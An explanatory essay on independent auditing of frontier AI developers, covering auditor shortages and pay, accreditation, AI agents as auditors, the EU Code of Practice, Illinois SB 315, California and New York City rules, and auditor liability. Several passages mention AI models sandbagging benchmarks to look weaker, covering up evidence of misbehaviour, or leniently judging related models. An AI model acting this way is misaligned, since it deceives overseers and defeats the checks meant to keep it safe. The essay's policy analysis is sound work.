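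Evaluators need security specialists to test models' hacking skills, to keep dangerous agents inside test environments and to protect their own systems. METR (2026) disclosed two attacks by outsiders that year. In March, attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense. Later, attackers systematically probed METR's publicly accessible infrastructure. METR investigated with security consultants and believes that neither attack exposed sensitive information. An evaluator that holds test results for unreleased models and confidential documents from four developers will probably attract more capable attackers than these.

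Auditing is a separate skill from testing models. An auditor has to choose a representative sample, trace claims back to the original records, notice which documents are missing and decide which errors matter. A researcher who is excellent at testing models may never have done any of this. Kahn notes that few people understand both the technology and governance, and that the companies they would audit often hire those who do.

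### Pay and the pull of the developers

Evaluators compete with developers for staff. METR's *Careers* page calls its base salaries competitive with those at top AI companies. METR's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), a March job advert, offered $285,548 to $503,116 a year. Another advert, METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, offered a base salary of $250,000 to $450,000 and said METR might pay exceptional researchers much more. But METR is a non-profit and has no shares to offer, and shares can be worth far more than a salary at a company whose value is rising quickly.

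AI companies also strongly attract experts from outside computer science. Hashim (2026), in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, reports that median pay for American professors of philosophy, political science and economics is $80,000 to $124,000, while an entry-level economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. He lists three economists and two philosophers who had recently moved to Anthropic or Google DeepMind. OpenAI had also hired Dean Ball, a co-author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. Hashim thinks access may tempt these people even more than money, since the most important work happens where outsiders can't see it.

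People also move from developers to evaluators. Barnes worked at OpenAI for three years before she founded METR, and Miles Brundage left OpenAI before he founded AVERI. Such moves give evaluators knowledge that is hard to get elsewhere. But these are individual cases, and without a count of moves in both directions, nobody can say whether evaluators lose more experienced people to developers than they gain.

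### People, skills or independence

Plenty of people want to work on AI safety. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, had risen about twentyfold in three years, and that its admission rate was almost as low as Harvard's. Many of the applicants could presumably learn to evaluate models, but they can't lead an audit yet, and training each one takes time from an experienced mentor who could otherwise be doing audits.

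The shortage is therefore mainly of people with experience in a few specialities. Independence rules make it worse. Brundage and colleagues worry that excluding everyone who owns a developer's shares would leave too few auditors. They would bar shareholders from leading an audit of the company but let them do narrow technical tasks as subcontractors if they disclose their holdings. This is a sensible compromise for tasks whose results someone else can check. It is riskier for elicitation, because nobody can tell from the results whether a specialist stopped trying a little early.

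Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, disagrees with Barnes about what is holding the field back. He told CNBC that the problem is money, because evaluators lack a viable business model. Both may be right about different organisations. METR can pay salaries close to those of developers and still can't find enough people, while in January AVERI had raised only a little over half of a modest two-year budget. Insecure funding can also lead to a shortage of experienced people later, because young researchers may hesitate to spend years learning a profession whose income depends on donors and on the goodwill of a few companies.

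### Accreditation and training

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several tiers. The first tier would certify basic knowledge of AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Further certificates would cover specialities such as alignment, biosecurity and information security. Organisations could earn accreditation through their certified staff and quality controls. People without a certificate could still do limited work, such as technical analysis, and learn on the job.

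Accreditation helps customers recognise competent auditors, but it doesn't add to their number, and badly chosen requirements can reduce it. US states gradually raised the education required for an accounting licence to 150 hours of university credit, about a year more than an ordinary degree. *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* (Barrios, 2022) found that this reduced the number of people entering the profession, including strong candidates, and found no difference in quality between accountants licensed under the new rule and others. Requiring a particular degree or several years at an audit firm could also reduce the supply of AI auditors, because many of the best testers have neither.

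A practical examination would be a better filter. Candidates could audit a set of models, some with planted faults and some without, and examiners could count the faults each candidate found and the false alarms each raised. Nobody could pass by learning a checklist. The examination would have to change often, since models and the methods for hiding faults improve. The model audits would test only the technical part of the job. To test the rest, examiners could give candidates an invented company's records, in which one document contradicts another.

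Academics are the largest untapped source of technical skill. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving supplementary training to professors, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students, who could use the extra income and experience. The hosts of *ModelTalk* raised the related idea of jury duty for AI researchers. With each serving one six-week term a year, 192 researchers could supply all 1,152 person-weeks of the starting estimate. At the lower end of METR's March salary range, a term would pay about $33,000, a large sum for a professor and an even larger one for a student.

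Staffing audits with academics and students would have practical problems. Academics teach for most of the year and can't always leave when a developer announces a release with ten days' notice. Each audit would bring in new people who need to learn the developer's systems. A student who hopes for a job at the company also has a reason to judge it leniently. Universities lack the computing power to train frontier models, though this matters less during an audit on the developer's machines than for learning the skills beforehand. Academics would be most useful for checking other auditors' reasoning and for work they can prepare months in advance, such as building tests.

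### Mixed teams and large firms

Since few people have every skill, Brundage told Kahn that he favours "dream teams". Such a team might include staff from an audit firm, security specialists paid to break into networks, people from an AI safety non-profit and an academic, all under a lead auditor.

A joint team of one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research found serious weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring within three weeks. But two people can settle everything by talking to each other. In a team drawn from five organisations, each may assume that another has checked something, and Brundage and colleagues warn that responsibility can become diluted. OpenAI's four assessors each have a separate question, and no lead auditor has to check for gaps between those questions.

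A lead auditor could also merely sign a report that a subcontractor wrote. Brundage and colleagues cite research on financial audits in which results improved once lead auditors had to sign their findings. But a signature helps only if the person signing can judge the work. An accountant can confirm that a sandbagging test took place on the recorded date, but can't tell whether the fine-tuning was good enough to expose a model that was holding back.

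Large accounting and consulting firms could supply people fastest. They have thousands of staff trained in sampling, records and confidentiality, as well as the security departments that small evaluators lack. Brundage and colleagues propose that these firms work with specialist evaluators, as subcontractors or in a consortium. Anthropic's contract with Accenture, through its AI business Faculty, is a first trial of a similar idea. Faculty's task includes assessing whether models act in line with human values, which is very different from ordinary accounting.

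Large financial audit firms know how to check whether a company followed its own release rules, and a lead auditor from one of them might be better at this than anyone at METR. But Arthur Andersen and EY showed that size and long experience don't make a firm independent or careful. It would therefore make sense for large firms to examine records and controls and for specialists to examine the models, with the power to publish their own view if the lead auditor softens it.

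### AI agents as auditors

An AI agent can read thousands of transcripts overnight, which no small team can do, and repeat the same procedure for each new model. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate procedures wherever feasible, partly so that another auditor can rerun them.

How much staff time this saves depends on how much work is left for people. Suppose that running tests and reading transcripts takes 60% of the hours in an audit, and that agents cut those hours by four fifths, leaving one fifth for people to check the results. The starting estimate then falls from 25 people to 13. Even if agents did all of the 60% perfectly, the audit would still need ten people to choose the questions, interview staff, weigh the evidence and argue with the developer about the conclusions. These shares are invented, but any realistic ones would also limit the savings.

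The experiments with planted faults and the Hugging Face investigation support using agents as assistants, because the agents reviewed far more material than people could but often missed or misread what mattered. Agents have improved since some of these trials, so they will probably take on a larger share of the work.

An auditor who relies on agents takes on new risks. The best agents run on models made by the companies under audit, and a model might share the blind spots of the one it examines or judge it too leniently. METR's *Updates* warn that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and recommend treating the tools that observe them as critical to security. An auditing agent is one of these tools. Auditors could reduce these risks by running agents built on models from two developers and mixing in transcripts with known faults to see how many each agent catches.

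Automation also increases the demand for audits. According to Rodriguez, METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's progress. If faster research leads developers to release twice as many models, the example would require 26 people instead of 13, which would cancel the saving.

### The danger of growing too fast

An organisation that doubles in a year has at least as many newcomers as experienced staff. By October 2026 at least 22 of Vals AI's roughly 30 employees had been there for less than a year, and the same may have been true of two in five people at METR. Newcomers can be excellent, and METR's careful hiring process can include programming tests, unpaid interviews and paid trial work, typically ending with about two days in its office. But experienced staff have to run this process and train the people they hire in the same months that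 demand for their own work is highest.

Expanding the workforce quickly is riskier in AI auditing than in a field with settled methods. New financial auditors can follow detailed standards, yet inspectors still find too little evidence in many audits. Evaluators told NPR that the science of AI evaluation is far from sufficient. New AI auditors therefore learn a good deal from their colleagues' judgement, and in a rapidly growing organisation each experienced colleague has more newcomers to teach.

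The pressure on the auditing field to grow comes partly from people who want more scrutiny. Brundage and colleagues warn that demanding more than auditors can deliver encourages them to cut corners. For example, if every release had to be audited at a high level of assurance but there were only enough specialists for a third of them, the requirement would create a market for people willing to approve the rest without a proper audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that investors, insurers and regulators base their demands on realistic estimates of how many audits of a given quality the field can supply.

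Those estimates require a measure of auditors' quality as well as a count of staff. Repeating some audits would help to measure quality, but it would occupy specialists who could be auditing other developers. In the starting estimate, repeating one audit in ten would take 115 person-weeks, or two and a half people working full-time for a year. That is a small amount of staff time for finding out whether the second hundred auditors are as good as the first hundred.

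## Audit laws and what happened where audits were required

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers, but the requirement doesn't begin until 2028. The European Union expects companies that sign a voluntary code to undergo outside testing. Nobody has yet carried out an audit under the Illinois law, so the best evidence on how such a mandate works comes from other fields, especially a New York City law on hiring software.

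The table gives the position in December 2026. A dash means the public descriptions discussed here do not cover the point.

| Rule | Status | Whom it covers | What outsiders examine | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary; the AI Act behind it has been enforceable since August 2026 | Companies that signed, for models with systemic risk | The model, through tests | The EU's AI Office |
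| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026; audits from 2028 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Compliance with the Act and the company's own framework | The public and state officials, with redactions |
| California SB 813 | Signed in September 2026; in effect from January 2027 | Developers that volunteer | AI systems and models | – |
| California AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026 | AI auditors | – | – |
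| New York RAISE Act | In effect from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | No audit required | – |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026; voluntary | Six companies | Safety practices | – |

### The European code and its exceptions

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out the details and names four such risks: loss of control over a model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. A company that signs the Code can use it to show that it obeys the law, but if it refuses, as Meta did in 2025, it has to show this in some other way.

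The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models* reports that the first draft of the Code called for bodies such as the AI Office and outside evaluators to test models independently before deployment. Appendix 3.5 of the final Code still requires signatories to use independent evaluators, with two exceptions.

A company can skip the outside tests if its new model is at least as safe as a "safe reference model", which must have gone through the full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared. The new model must score no higher on quick benchmarks, apart from minor differences, and the company must not foresee any materially different way it could cause harm. A new flagship model will rarely qualify, because developers build it to score higher. A model exempted this way can't serve as a reference, which stops small increases from adding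 up over a series of exempted models. But the company runs the benchmarks, and a model that deliberately underperforms on them could appear weaker than it is.

The company can also proceed without external evaluators if it looked for qualified ones and failed to appoint any. It has to start looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Andrew Freedman, who heads the non-profit Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. A search for a rare speciality could therefore fail even if the company searched in good faith. It could also fail because the company offered terms that no careful evaluator would accept, and the Code gives no explicit way to distinguish the two cases.

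The Code entitles evaluators to adequate access, information and time. It mentions access to internal activations, gradients and helpful-only models only "as appropriate", and it gives 20 business days as an example of a suitable period, not a minimum. According to NPR, SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for testing GPT-6 Astra, but SecureBio received four and narrowed its assessment. OpenAI has signed the Code, but four days alone would not prove a breach, since the company could argue that a narrow test needs less time or that other evaluators covered the rest.

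The Code counts an evaluator as independent only if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. This could exclude an organisation that earns much of its income from one developer, and perhaps one that relies on developers for models and computing power. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but NPR reports that it has disclosed that free computing and access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. The Code also forbids signatories from storing or analysing test inputs and outputs without the evaluators' permission, which helps keep test questions private.

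According to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories to the code must submit a report on each model before release, including details of external evaluations. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

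### What Illinois requires

SB 315 passed the Illinois Senate by 52 votes to five and the House by 110 to none, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). It was signed on 6 July, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires audits of developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Each must publish a framework explaining how it identifies and manages catastrophic risks, broadly the risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. It must then hire a third party every year to audit its compliance.

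The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people who understand frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. It is unclear whether a joint business such as Anthropic's with Accenture would count as a financial interest. Daniel Didech, the bill's chief sponsor in the House, argued that small specialist firms and international accounting firms could already do the work, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Lawmakers still postponed the start from 2027 to 2028.

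Auditors get "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted copies of what the developer publishes. The Act doesn't expressly let them test a model or interview staff, although an auditor could argue that "materials" covers a model. The developer may require auditors to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

The Act's whistleblower protection also leaves out reports to auditors and outside evaluators. It covers safety staff only when they report a danger or a violation to state or federal authorities, their superiors, or colleagues with the power to investigate. An employee who told an auditor too much would have to look to other laws for protection, even though the dismissals at OpenAI had shown why staff might fear such conversations.

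The auditor's report must state whether the developer "substantially complied", describe material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. It must also explain the audit's methods, disclose conflicts of interest and include the lead auditor's signature. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact trade secrets and information that could harm security or public safety, but must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can. State officials can request the report, but the Act entitles them only to a redacted version. A regulator who suspects a company has redacted too much may therefore have to use other powers to see the full text.

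Two details could weaken the audits. The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which exist for company accounts but not yet for frontier AI. And the maximum penalty for a first violation, such as failing to have an audit, is $1 million, rising to $3 million for later ones. Brundage and colleagues estimated that an audit at AAL-2 would cost $1 million or more, so the first fine might cost no more than the audit. Under the EU's rules, a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would risk a fine of up to $1.5 billion. The Act's fine alone would not deter a well-known company from skipping an audit, though bad publicity probably would.

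### Complying with a policy and being safe

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work as intended. This shift is useful because an auditor could discover that staff used a model before the promised tests were finished, or that nobody read the alerts from a monitoring system.

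But a company can follow its own policy and still release a dangerous model. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to add extra safeguards to any model that solves 80% of a set of hacking problems. A new model solves 78%, and the company releases it without the safeguards. The auditor can truthfully report full compliance, even if the right threshold would have been 50%, because the Act requires the company to define thresholds but lets it choose the levels. The company could also raise the threshold to 90% and publish the change, with its reasons, up to 30 days later.

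Because the Act also lets the attorney general fine a company for breaking its own framework, each precise promise creates a legal risk. A company with cautious lawyers may replace "we will delay release" with "we will consider appropriate measures", which is much harder to violate. This would weaken the policy and make the audit easier to pass. Auditors could expose the problem by stating, in the required description of their methods, which commitments were too vague to check.

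The boundary between compliance and safety is less clear when a policy depends on a technical finding. In late 2026, Anthropic and its critics disagreed about whether Claude Mythos 5.2 had crossed a threshold for speeding up AI research. An auditor deciding whether Anthropic had followed its policy would have to address that question, which would take an evaluator's skills. Interpreting "compliance" strictly would bring the auditor close to judging safety, but a lenient interpretation would let the auditor accept any threshold decision the company had documented.

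No American law described here requires outsiders to test a frontier model. Illinois requires developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, when they release a model, to summarise those evaluators' involvement. A developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the law should require external evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

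### Voluntary schemes in California and Washington

Neither California's frontier AI law nor New York's RAISE Act requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required annual third-party audits from 2026, but the governor vetoed it.

California has since chosen to set up a system of auditors without requiring developers to hire them. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes the law as a voluntary framework under the state's Government Operations Agency. It establishes "independent verification organisations" to assess AI systems and sets requirements for their expertise and methods. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, analysing an earlier version of the bill, called them in effect "super-auditors",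 able to judge whether a system goes beyond the legal minimum. Developers that request such an assessment could get an answer to the question that an Illinois compliance audit may leave open.

AB 1405, which the governor signed on the same day, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. A registry would at least make auditors easier to find and to hold to the same standards. The two laws may matter more if another state, an insurer or a large customer starts requiring audits and needs a list of qualified firms.

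At the federal level, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia promised in the accord of 29 September 2026 to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". NPR notes that the accord signalled no government regulation for now. The words "or evaluator" allow a company to keep the promise with a narrow test of one model. The FRONTIER Act is a bill in Congress. Developers could comply with Illinois's SB 315 by following a federal law instead, if that law required audits at least as strict and met the state's other conditions.

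### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, applies to employers that use automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must check the tool for racial and gender bias every year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. By a common rule of thumb, that is the lowest acceptable ratio, but the law doesn't forbid employers to use a tool with a lower one.

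In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants, searching as a job applicant would. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13.

These figures don't prove that the other employers broke the law. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions, and the city's rules define that phrase narrowly. An employer that lets a manager make the final choice may conclude that its software doesn't count. Nobody outside the company can see how much weight the manager gives to the software's score, so a missing audit could mean that the employer has no such tool, has one it considers exempt, or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

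Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers' discretion over whether to publish could have produced the same pattern. Suppose that 70% of employers have tools that meet the threshold, and that 10% of them publish their audits, compared with 1% of the other employers. About 96% of the published audits would then show an acceptable result, compared with 70% of the tools in use.

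Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had not created an effective auditing regime. Auditors had trouble getting data and disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Because the law left key terms unclear, auditors, software vendors and employers decided among themselves what it meant.

The city's enforcement was weak as well. The New York State Comptroller reviewed it in December 2025 and found that the responsible city department had received only two complaints in two years. Few applicants know that software rejected them, so a system that relies on complaints will seldom receive any. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

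Illinois avoids part of this problem because revenue and computing power determine who must have an audit, and these are harder to reinterpret than the influence of a hiring score. The state will also publish a list of the large developers that have filed the required disclosure statements, so anyone can notice if a listed company has published no report. Under the Illinois law, developers still have the kind of discretion that undermined the New York law, but mostly over the content of the policies that auditors check. Enforcement depends on the attorney general's office alone, which will need staff who can recognise a poor audit.

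### When an audit gives false reassurance

A weak audit can do harm if people trust it more than they should. Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer's safety controls have a serious fault. The auditor approves every developer with sound controls, but also 95% of those with faulty ones. After a clean report, the chance of a fault is still about 9.5%. If the hospital wrongly believes that the auditor catches nine faults in ten, it will estimate the chance at 1.1% and may use the model for work it would otherwise have considered too risky.

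A breast implant scandal shows how this can happen when the auditor examines procedures rather than the product. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled implants with cheap industrial silicone for about a decade, until 2010. EU law required an approved private body to assess the manufacturer, and TÜV Rheinland certified PIP's quality system. The company knew when inspectors were coming and hid the evidence. Hundreds of thousands of women received the implants, which carried a European safety mark. The inspectors could have discovered the fraud by testing the implants or comparing the company's purchases of approved silicone with its output.

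An Illinois auditor who read only frameworks and records could make the same mistake. Brundage and colleagues propose tracing computing use and checking that the tested model is the deployed one, which would serve the same purpose in an AI audit as counting the silicone.

Supporters of modest early audits reasonably reply that even thin audits can find gross failures and give auditors and companies practice they will need for deeper ones. Brundage and colleagues recommend starting at AAL-1 but warn that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise. Whether a thin audit helps or harms depends largely on how others use it. There is little risk if a customer treats it as one weak piece of evidence. The risk is greater if a legislature drops plans for stronger rules because audits exist, or if a court treats a certificate as proof of care.

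An audit report is harder to ignore when the audited company has to respond to it. Cooley compares the Illinois law with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires annual audits of the largest online platforms. A platform that gets anything less than a fully positive opinion has a month to explain how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or justify not doing so. Illinois auditors must recommend improvements where they find material deviations, but the Illinois law doesn't require developers to respond.

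### Private auditors or government testers

Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors and propose that an American "auditor of auditors" oversee them. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval over its standards. Governments could also create demand for audits without a general law by requiring them for the AI systems they buy, with stricter terms for defence and health.

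One argument for direct government testing is that a state can compel access to a model, which a private auditor can't do. Under the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the source code. Government testers can also use classified knowledge about weapons, which a company may not be allowed to see, and they don't depend on the developer for business.

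Government evaluators are vulnerable to politics, which caused UK AISI to lose access to new models for a time. A government that wants its companies to win a technological race may not welcome bad news about their models, and one that uses the models in its armed forces has a further conflict of interest.

Public supervision can fail too, as it did in New York City. The main lesson is that supervisors need to look for violations themselves, and that someone else should occasionally check the supervisors. In a voluntary scheme such as California's, developers may also pick the most lenient verifier, as factories in Gujarat apparently did when they chose their own auditors.

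The two approaches can be combined. Private firms could read records and test controls each year, while a public body repeats a sample of their work and tests the most dangerous capabilities itself. This would use scarce government specialists where legal powers and secret information matter most. It would also give the public body its own evidence about the models, so it could judge private auditors by more than their paperwork.

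### Liability and safe harbours

Illinois can fine developers, but SB 315 sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a careless report. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that only the attorney general can enforce the law and that private citizens cannot sue under it. Someone harmed after relying on a bad audit would have to sue under another law.

American courts have often made it difficult for anyone but the client to hold an auditor liable for negligence. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court held that accountants who had carelessly approved false accounts were not liable for negligence to a lender who was not their client. The judges feared that a small mistake could otherwise expose an accountant to unlimited claims from strangers. Accountants could still be liable for fraud, and later laws made other exceptions. For example, investors who buy shares in a public offering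 can sue the auditor of false accounts in the offering documents, though the auditor can escape liability by proving that it made a reasonable investigation. In the PIP case, a French appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021, more than ten years after the fraud came to light.

Liability gives auditors a reason to be careful, but unlimited liability could leave only large firms with deep reserves in the field. The non-profit METR spent about $8 million in 2024, while the catastrophes covered by the Illinois law start at $1 billion in damage. A non-profit that could face such a claim might stop auditing or write reports too vague to be wrong. Lawmakers could instead make auditors liable for negligence up to a fixed sum, require them to carry insurance for that amount, and set no limit for fraud.

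Evaluators also need protection from developers. Companies' terms of use can prohibit tests that reveal dangerous behaviour, and researchers who break those terms risk losing their accounts or being sued, as Longpre and colleagues (2024) pointed out. Their paper, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, proposed that companies promise not to sue or suspend people who test models in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. An auditor under contract can negotiate such a promise, so the proposal matters most for independent researchers. Brundage and colleagues would extend legal protection to auditors as well, provided they follow established good practice.

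A safe harbour for the developer is a riskier idea. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), the March 2025 version of SB 813 would have given developers civil immunity for harm caused by an AI system that an approved private body had certified. Immunity would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, which they otherwise lack under a voluntary scheme. But the injured person would have borne the loss when a certificate was mistaken, and developers would have had a strong incentive to seek the certificate that was easiest to get.

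A law could offer a weaker incentive by letting a developer present a clean audit in court as evidence that it took reasonable care. The injured person could reply that the audit was shallow, that the auditor lacked access or that the developer had changed the model since. Lawyers on both sides would have to examine what the auditor did, and a developer that expected to rely on its audit in court would have a reason to pay for a thorough one.
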